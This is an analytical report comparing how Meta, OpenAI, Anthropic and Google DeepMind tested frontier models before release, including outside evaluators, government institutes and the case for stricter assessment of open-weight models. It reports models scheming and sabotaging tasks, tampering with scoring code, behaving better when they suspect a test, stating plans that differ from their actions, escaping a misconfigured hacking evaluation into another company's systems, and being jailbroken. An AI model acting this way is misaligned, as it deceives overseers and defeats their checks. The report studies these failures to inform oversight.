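The next table compares the reports on three points. The entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 in the first two columns come from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 review.

| Model | Helpful-only version | Attempts per hacking exercise | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | In the phishing test | Not stated | Two studies with and without the model |
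| GPT-4o | In the biology study | 10 | One study with and without the model |
| o3 | Yes | 12 | Human scores on three biology tests |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 30 | One study with and without the model, plus expert scores |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None mentioned | None mentioned | No expert scores on its chemical and biological tests |
| Llama 4 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None reported |

Meta kept pace in 2024. It ran two experiments with people, one more than OpenAI, and was as frank about the limits of its hacking tests as any company in the comparison. OpenAI did better at testing with repeated attempts and at separating a model's ability from its refusals. But some of OpenAI's evidence also came from undemanding tests. The GPT-4o system card states that Apollo Research made only a "modest" effort at elicitation when it tested for scheming.

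Anthropic disclosed little about its elicitation that year. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes the company as saying it used "internal research techniques to acquire non-refusal model responses". This suggests that its staff tested the model without refusals, but does not show how well the techniques worked. Stein-Perlman also quotes Google DeepMind as saying it let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Turning off a filter that blocks finished answers does not produce a helpful-only model, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training.

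By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic routinely tested helpful-only versions of their models and gave models repeated attempts. Both also compared the models' scores with those of human experts. For example, OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer the same questions as its models on a test of fixing laboratory protocols. The scientists' median score was 42%, and the only version of o3 that beat it was the helpful-only model with web access.

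The Future of Life Institute found nothing about tools, repeated attempts or model versions in Meta's report on Llama 4 or Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies may have done this work without describing it. Google DeepMind published scores, which later testers could try to beat. Meta published neither the scores nor the method for Llama 4, so nobody outside the company could judge whether a low result reflected the model's limits or a weak test.

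In 2026 Meta gave far more detail about Muse Spark. It could not compare the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on most biology tests, because Claude refused too many of the questions and only Anthropic can test a Claude model without refusals. On Cybench, Meta counted a single attempt at each exercise, and Muse Spark solved 65.4% of them. Anthropic had allowed Claude Opus 4 thirty attempts, so Meta's stricter rule gives a lower estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

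Models have also become better at recognizing tests. Apollo Research told Meta that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta then found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. Meta did not find enough evidence to conclude that Muse Spark had deliberately underperformed on internal tests for dangerous abilities. But it acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could hold back and still produce believable scores. Better tools and more attempts would not reliably expose such a model, because it could hold back every time.

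## Who else tested the models before release

Meta did not name any independent evaluator or government institute that tested Llama 3.1 or Llama 4 before release. OpenAI and Anthropic named at least one for every model in this comparison. Google DeepMind used outside testers but did not name them in its reports. Outsiders may have tested the Llama models before release without announcing it, but the public has only Meta's account of how dangerous the models were.

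A company's own testers work for the people who want to release the model. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, and may have expertise in weapons or hacking that the company's staff lack. The value of their findings depends on which version of the model they test, how long they have it, and who decides what to publish.

### Four kinds of outsider

Arrangements vary from one release to the next, but they usually look like this:

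| | Access | Time | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired red-teamers | Unfinished versions of the model | Days to months | The developer |
| Independent evaluators | A near-final version, sometimes with its reasoning | A few weeks at most | The evaluator, within terms agreed with the developer |
| Government institutes | A near-final version, sometimes without safeguards | Weeks | The institute, which may withhold results or names |
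| Auditors | Internal records and staff, as well as models | Set by contract | Set by contract |

Hired red-teamers are the most common outside testers. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 people from 29 countries. They tested successive versions from early March to late June 2024, so part of their work came too late to affect the launch of the text version in May. Anthropic had the consultancy Deloitte test whether Claude Opus 4 could help with biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute. For Llama 3.1, Meta used outside experts in its weapons study and its red teaming but did not name them.

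This kind of testing can help developers fix problems before release, though readers learn only the results that the developer chooses to share. An outside team found a handful of working jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) in Muse Spark, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant before launch, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

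Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research publish under their own names and have a reputation to lose if they miss something. They also publish findings that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that o1 could scheme against its developers in a basic way, and that o3 did so less than o1 but would still sabotage tasks when this served its goals. An early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. OpenAI and Anthropic released the models anyway, but the findings were public.

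In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret.

Evaluators complain most about having too little time. METR warned that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds. It still found the model trying to cheat in 1% to 2% of its attempts, for instance by tampering with the code that scored its work. Later in 2025, OpenAI brought in nine outside groups to test GPT-5, including METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes. None had continuous access for more than three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

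Government institutes can bring in people with security clearances and knowledge that private testers lack. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, also founded as an AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both depend on companies to volunteer their models.

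Neither institute is obliged to publish. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the British institute's first results, in May 2024, covered five leading models but identified them only by colours such as red and purple. The institute's *Fourth progress report* mentioned that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, but did not name the model. Tests reported this way may help a government or a developer, but they cannot help an outsider decide whether to trust a particular model.

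Unlike evaluators, who test the model itself, auditors check a developer's claims and procedures against its internal records. They can find out whether the company ran a hacking test as it described, on the version it released, and whether it followed its own rules afterwards. None of the four companies reported an audit of this kind for its 2024 and 2025 models.

### The record for the matched models

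The table leaves out hired red-teamers because all four companies used them in some form. "Not disclosed" means that the company did not report such testing, though some may have taken place.

| Model | Independent evaluators | Government institutes before release |
|---|---|---|
| **Summer 2024** | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GPT-4o | METR, Apollo Research | Not disclosed |
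| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | METR (a first look) | UK |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside groups, unnamed | Not disclosed |
| **Spring 2025** | | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| o3 | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | US and UK |
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research | US and UK |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outside groups, unnamed in the card | Not the UK; US not disclosed |

In summer 2024 outside testing was still patchy at all four companies. OpenAI had two independent evaluators test GPT-4o but reported no government test. One of them, Apollo Research, ran 14 sets of tasks and found that GPT-4o reasoned well about other people's beliefs when it answered questions but applied that reasoning poorly when it had to act. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

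Anthropic gave the British institute a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. Anthropic published no scores for that model, so an outside check mattered more than it would have for GPT-4o. But the public did not see the British results and had to trust that the institute would have objected to anything alarming.

By spring 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had used both kinds of outside tester on their leading models. The Future of Life Institute counted about five pages on outside evaluations in OpenAI's report on o3, two in Anthropic's on Claude 4 and half a page in Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It listed none for Llama 4.

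Google is the closest to Meta, since its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro neither names the outside testers nor gives their results. Five months after the launch, TIME established in *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* that the British institute had not had early access. A Google spokesperson said the company had shared the model with the institute, but Google had done so only after releasing it. The spokesperson also named three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Apollo's public list of assessments has no entry for any Gemini model, so its findings remain private.

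Even when a developer names an outside evaluator, therefore, the results may not be public. Google still did more than Meta, because it reported that outsiders had run their own tests for severe risks. As far as Meta described their work, its outside experts helped with tests that Meta designed and reported.

### What a joint government test looks like

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The first published result was for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, four months after the version compared in this report.

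The American and British institutes ran separate tests on the model at the same time. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards, and the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, when the company could still have delayed the model or strengthened its protections. The results became public on November 19, except for the British institute's biology results.

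In most cases the American testers could get round the model's safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public, and the British testers reported much the same. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could keep working on the safeguards after the release. The institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 that December.

In both reports, the institutes compared each model with earlier ones and left the company to decide whether it was safe enough to release. A developer that submits its model keeps control of the release, which makes it harder to see what Meta would have lost by submitting its own.

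### What Meta disclosed about governments

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Meta and eight other companies agreed in principle to let governments test new models before and after release, as Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* reported. The agreement was voluntary and set no dates.

Six months later, in April 2024, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute early access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

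Clegg's objection is a reasonable argument for having one government test a model instead of many. A dozen governments each asking for several weeks with a model would delay its release and add little knowledge, and the British and American institutes had agreed to work together partly for this reason. But Meta did not report that the American institute had tested Llama 3.1 either. In its post on the day of release, Meta wrote that it supported the new safety institutes and worked with NIST, the standards agency that housed the American one, on common definitions and evaluations, but it mentioned no government test of the model.

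There is also no public record of either institute testing Llama 4. The American and British institutes both tested OpenAI and Anthropic models that spring, so they were able and willing to do the work. The British institute had tested at least one model without naming it, so a confidential test of a Llama model is possible. If there was one, Meta, by not disclosing it, gave up the most persuasive evidence it could have offered for its claim that the models were safe to release.

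### Testing after the weights are public

Meta can reply that it gave every evaluator access to its models for as long as they liked, not just two or three it had picked. Evaluators can also test Llama more thoroughly than most can test a closed model, because they can retrain it, remove its refusals and inspect its internal computations as it runs.

These advantages matter because the developer of a closed model can limit what outside testers see. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the British institute examined whether four models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not that of GPT-5. A developer cannot withhold an open-weight model's reasoning in this way.

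Outsiders tested Llama 3.1 and learned things that Meta had not reported. In December 2024, Apollo Research published a test that Meta had left out in July. Apollo studied whether six leading models would scheme if strongly nudged to pursue a goal, and found most of them, including Llama 3.1 405B, capable of basic scheming.

By then people had been downloading the weights for more than four months. Apollo's finding was not an emergency, because the model was too weak to do much with the ability, but Meta could not have recalled the downloaded copies if it had been. A late finding about an open-weight model mainly helps people building defences and the developer planning its next release.

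The most official evaluation of Llama 3.1 did not test for dangerous abilities, which casts doubt on the argument's further assumption that somebody will do so once the weights are out. The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the 405B model together in October and November 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the work. They used three public benchmarks covering school mathematics problems, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and general knowledge in fourteen languages.

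The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and the model was mostly a convenient object to practise on. What they learned is useful all the same:

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (first result 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The institutes' first results on the mathematics problems differed by more than five points, even though all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and found that the gap came from differences in how they extracted the answers and how much text they let the model write. After Singapore corrected its figure, the results nearly agreed.

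The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team put in more effort. It let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its prompts, and its score was more than nine points higher than that of the British team, which used basic instructions. This score had no bearing on safety, but on a test of weapons knowledge, a gap that size could decide whether a model falls above or below a threshold, and a team working alone would not know that its score was too low. This is a good reason to have a second team test a model before release, whether or not the weights are then made public.

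A company can also give an evaluator three weeks with a model before publishing the weights. OpenAI had outsiders review its work on gpt-oss before releasing it. Meta's reasons why testing can continue after an open release don't justify waiting until then to start.

### Apollo Research on Muse Spark

Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026, is the first Meta model in this comparison for which the company named its outside testers. Apollo Research tested it for sabotage, evasion of oversight, attempts to copy itself out of Meta's control, and deliberate underperformance.

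Muse Spark's reasoning showed a record level of evaluation awareness (recognition that it is being tested). In Apollo Research's scenarios, it often wrote that it was facing an "alignment test", sometimes naming Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was being evaluated. Apollo saw little scheming in realistic settings, but much more when it gave the model a strong goal and conditions that favoured scheming. It is unclear how reassuring the results from realistic settings are if the model had guessed that they were tests.

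Meta then checked whether this awareness changed the model's behaviour. It used another language model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs of suspicion, and compared the answers in which Muse Spark had voiced suspicion with those in which it had not. The difference was statistically significant in 3 of 20 evaluations:

| Evaluation | Suspicion voiced | No suspicion voiced |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer unanswerable questions (higher is better) | 82% | 57% |
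| Inventing details of missing images (lower is better) | 14% | 32% |
| Obeying the right instructions when they conflict (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.82 |

In all three, the model did better when it suspected a test. This should worry testers because it makes a model look safer than it will be in use. Meta rightly called the analysis preliminary. Questions that look like tests may also be easier to get right, in which case the suspicion would not explain the better results. The method also misses a model that recognizes a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

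Muse Spark's output included suspicion that it was being tested in 17.6% of samples on public benchmarks and in 1.0% on Meta's unpublished ones. One possible reason is that its training data included descriptions of the public tests. If so, publishing a test in detail makes it less useful for the next model, and government institutes have a better reason to keep their tests secret than the companies' comfort. However, outsiders can't check a secret test.

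Meta could not compare Muse Spark's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, because their developers do not show outsiders the models' full reasoning. Apollo's ranking covers only models that Apollo has tested. Other companies' models have the same problem, and Apollo Research (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those that speculated about being in a test. Apollo considers access to a model's reasoning a primary way to detect the problem, and companies grant that access voluntarily.

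Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, put Muse Spark in 979 scenarios in which a safe tool and a harmful one would do the job equally well, then applied pressure, such as an approaching deadline, over twelve messages. According to Meta, Muse Spark chose the harmful tool 24.5% of the time. Scale AI had not tested the three models that Meta used for comparison elsewhere, but two slightly older ones chose the harmful tool more often, GPT-5.2 in 34.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 52.9%. Muse Spark's stated plan matched what it did in only 55% of cases, so someone reading its reasoning would have missed some of the harmful choices.

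Outside testing continued with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, had found the original Muse Spark easier to trick with planted instructions than its rivals. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reports that a single such attack succeeded 6.1% of the time against the original model and 0.3% of the time against the new one. Meta also let a small group of external users try the new version before launch.

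Irregular, the security company formerly known as Pattern Labs, misconfigured a hacking evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1, and the model got access to the internet and broke into another company's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Meta was the third major developer to disclose such a breach, after Anthropic and OpenAI. As models get better at hacking, giving outside evaluators access to them becomes a risk, and those evaluators will need security closer to the developers' own.

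### Government agreements and auditors in 2026

Meta was slower than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reach a testing agreement with the US government. On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that provide for evaluations before release, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. Developers may give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

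That left Meta as the only major American developer without such an agreement, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which cited reporting by the New York Times. The administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models. Meta replied on June 23 that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. It had released Muse Spark eleven weeks earlier. In August, Zuckerberg proposed that companies give the government copies of new models during training, which would go further than the agreement Meta had not yet signed in June.

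The US government has since become less open about the terms of its testing. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers offer the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Testing under unpublished rules may still catch a dangerous model, but the public has little reason to trust it.

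Anthropic gave the British institute early access in 2024 but in September declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wide variety of outside testers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, comes closer to an audit than anything available for the models of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic gave METR internal data so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research, which a test of the finished model could not have shown. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the company's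 August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, since METR could publicly disagree with the company.

Outside audits may soon become routine. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors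 must check. Hiring auditors is still a larger step for Meta than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which were already letting named outsiders test their models when Meta released Llama 3.1.

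## Whether open release calls for a stricter assessment

A developer that plans to release a model's weights has good reason to test the model harder without its safeguards, and to leave a wider margin below the point where it would call the model dangerous. It has less reason to expand the range of dangers it tests for. The right margin depends partly on what people can already do with other tools, and this is the main argument for assessing open models less strictly.

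### The case for a stricter assessment

A developer cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies if it had found a similar fault.

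Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and undoing its safety training takes few resources. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that altered versions may fail a safety test that the original passed, and that nobody has to check them before using them.

Altering and running a very large model takes skill and expensive hardware, so most would-be attackers could not do it themselves. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. Under the framework, testers should measure the greatest capability that a well-resourced group could get from the weights.

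After release, a closed developer can monitor how people misuse its model and find problems that its tests missed. An open developer has little to rely on beyond its licence. Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use, but people allegedly used Llama models for Chinese military purposes, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

The tools around a model keep improving after its release, so the developer has to allow for later gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 60% on some test, and expects better tools to add 15 points over two years. It could offer a closed model that scores 50% and test it again as the tools improve. Releasing the same model's weights would be a mistake, because the score could reach 65% after the developer has lost the ability to recall them.

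Some safeguards partly survive release. If a developer removes text about dangerous biology from the training data, the model never learns much of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which this made a model more than ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as safeguards added later did. A developer that filters its data well could reasonably allow for that in its assessment. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a document or through web search. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

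A more serious objection is that the argument for strictness applies to every open model, even a small one that needs no weapons test, because nobody can recall or monitor any of them. Tse and colleagues therefore match the amount of testing to the model's capability. They want the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard tests for models level with them, and simplified tests for models well below them. By that rule, Llama 3.1, which was level with GPT-4o, needed a full standard assessment, and Llama 4 needed much less.

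### The case for a lighter one

The opposing view is that a developer should answer only for the marginal risk of its release, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. If an attacker can find the same instructions in a library, withholding the model would not stop them from getting those instructions. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. (Foundation models are large models that others adapt for many uses.) One of the paper's 25 authors worked at Meta.

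1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They considered the analyses insufficient on their own to show that open models had added to the risk, but did not call them wrong.

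They then tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good search tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, so the method can also count against releasing a model. People were already making such images with open models, some of which run on a phone, and plausible defences seemed hard to find.

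The answer on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British AI Security Institute had ever measured, so anyone relying on that answer today needs to redo the analysis.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered marginal risk in a July 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Meta released Llama 3.1 the same month. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and prepare to act.

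NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than each of three others: the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from open models already in circulation. Meta had asked for the first two comparisons in its comment to the agency. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

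#### Choosing the baseline

The result depends heavily on what a developer compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a pre-AI baseline, which includes only the technology people had before modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

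A baseline that includes existing AI models moves with every release. If each new model raises an amateur's chance of building a weapon by two percentage points over the previous model, the chance will have risen by twenty points after ten models, even though each developer could truthfully report a small increase.

Some companies have written this kind of comparison into their rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, found safety frameworks that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk, and that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks. NTIA made a milder version of the point, warning that releasing an unsafe open model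 is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

Meta has used both kinds of baseline. In its Llama 3 weapons study, the control teams had only the internet, which is close to a pre-AI baseline. The "net new" rule in its 2025 framework is less demanding, because the baseline is existing tools, which could include a rival's model.

#### Leaks and jailbreaks

Users jailbreak closed models, and some developers sell fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed release is safe. Weights can also leak. Meta intended its first LLaMA model, released in 2023, for approved researchers, but someone put the weights online within weeks.

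However, the developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards after someone gets round them. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter notes that the usual repairs, such as screening the data that users send, do not work reliably on open weights. Current safeguards also differ widely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI. The closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking tests. A determined attacker might still have got round Claude's refusals, but doing so would have taken effort.

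Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do anything that a user of an open model can, which is a good reason to test closed models too without their safeguards. It does little to justify testing open models less, because a theft may never happen and the thief may keep the weights private.

#### Defenders and researchers

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from Britain's AISI, agrees with Meta that open weights allow wider scrutiny. Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own computers to look for weaknesses in their own systems without sending confidential data to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

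These benefits should count in the decision to release a model. They do not make the model less able to help an attacker, so they do not justify measuring that ability less carefully. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method offers no way to weigh benefits against risks.

Defenders also need time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. A company that releases a leading model's weights at launch removes that time. It can keep most of the benefits of open release by giving vetted security teams and researchers access first and publishing the weights later, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

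#### The cost of testing

Testing takes money and expert time, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. If the law required weapons-risk testing for every open model, it might drive out all but the companies that already dominate the field. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue for testing that informs regulators without imposing an excessive burden. They want developers to use the less burdensome of two equally effective evaluations, and researchers to document the burden of each test so that others can compare tests.

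This is a good argument for making tests cheaper for small developers, or for having a government institute pay for them. It doesn't apply to Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. Excessive testing also isn't usually the problem at present. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches to evaluating open models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

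### A worked example

Much of the disagreement comes down to three quantities:

- *h* is the chance per year that the model leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, if anyone can use it without safeguards.
- *s* is the share of this misuse that a closed developer's safeguards would stop.
- *t* is the number of years until somebody else releases an equally capable open model.

If the developer keeps the model closed, the added chance of catastrophe is *h* × (1 − *s*) per year. If it releases the weights, the chance is *h*. The difference is *h* × *s* per year, and it lasts until an equal open model appears, after which attackers can use that one instead. For small chances, the risk that comes from opening the model is therefore about

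*h* × *s* × *t*.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. Assume that the developer will accept an added risk of at most 0.2%.

| Case | *h* | *s* | *t* | Added risk | Release the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 80% | 6 months | 0.4% | No |
| Less dangerous model | 0.1% | 80% | 6 months | 0.04% | Yes |
| Leaky safeguards at closed developers | 1% | 20% | 6 months | 0.1% | Yes |
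| Equal open model next month | 1% | 80% | 1 month | 0.07% | Yes |
| Equal open model in two years | 1% | 80% | 2 years | 1.6% | No |

Four of the five cases have the same *h*, so the model is equally dangerous in each, but the verdict changes. Two people who agree about a model's abilities can still disagree about releasing it if one of them thinks jailbreaks make closed safeguards nearly worthless or expects a competitor to publish an equally capable model within weeks.

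Tests for dangerous capabilities help estimate only *h*. A developer can estimate *s* by attacking the safeguards of closed models, but it has to forecast *t*. The best recent evidence on *t* is about hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. With *h* and *s* as in the starting case, the added risk is 0.27% for a wait of four months and 0.67% for a wait of ten months.

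The wait also differs between skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the British and American institutes found Kimi K3, a newer open model, better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading closed models and unable to solve the hardest exploit-writing problems. A developer should therefore estimate *t* separately for each danger.

For Llama 3.1, Meta could only guess at *t*, because no open model matched it at its release. A few months before Llama 4 came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model comparable to one of OpenAI's closed models, so *t* was probably close to zero for most dangers. By this calculation, Meta had a much better case for a light assessment of Llama 4 than of Llama 3.1.

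The formula omits the benefits of release and treats *h* as constant, although better tools may raise it. It also treats other developers' behaviour as fixed. If every company releases its model because it expects the others to release theirs soon, the companies are partly causing the short wait themselves. Tse and colleagues warn that small risks from successive releases add up. Ten releases that each add an independent 0.1% risk come to about 1% in total, five times what the developer in the example would accept from one release.

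An error in *h* causes a proportional error in the calculated risk. Suppose weak testing leads a developer to estimate *h* at 0.2% when it is really 1%. With the other values unchanged from the starting case, the developer calculates an added risk of 0.08% and releases a model whose true added risk is 0.4%. If the model is closed, the developer can correct the error when someone finds it.

### Three ways to be stricter

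People who call for a stricter assessment of open models may want tests for more dangers, more thorough elicitation, or a lower threshold for refusing release. The arguments do not support all three equally.

| Argument | More dangers | Deeper elicitation | Threshold for refusing release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the weights | No support | Some support | Lower |
| Users can remove safeguards | No support | Strong support | Lower |
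| The developer cannot monitor use | Some support | No support | Lower |
| Tools improve after release | No support | Strong support | Lower |
| Equal tools are already available | No support | No support | Higher |
| Testing burdens small developers | Against | Against, for weak models | No effect |

Deeper elicitation has the best support, because refusals and filters offer little reassurance once attackers can remove them. A developer that argues from marginal risk still needs this elicitation, because it cannot show that its model adds little to what other tools provide until it knows what the model can do.

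The facts about open release are a reason to lower the threshold, and the availability of equally capable tools is a reason to raise it again. These adjustments need not cancel out. If the only equally capable models are closed and well guarded, then *s* is high and the threshold should stay low. If an equally capable open model is already on Hugging Face, refusing to release another one achieves very little. A developer can investigate both considerations before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* report assesses how dangerous an attacker could make the model and how far its release would advance what open models can do in biology.

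Open release is only a limited reason to test for more kinds of harm. The strongest case is for harms that the developer of a closed model could catch while people use it, such as fraud or sexual images of real people. The developer of an open model has to look for those before release or leave them to others.

The case for testing whether a model can do AI research barely depends on open release, since the danger can arise inside the company. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence. So the main reason to criticize Meta for not publishing such tests should be that it was building powerful models, whether or not it released the weights.

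### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from part of Article 53, which deals with documentation. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category that would include a leading model. The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train the model. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the exemption would not have covered a model of that size. Llama's licence limits the number of users, so it would probably not have counted as open source anyway.

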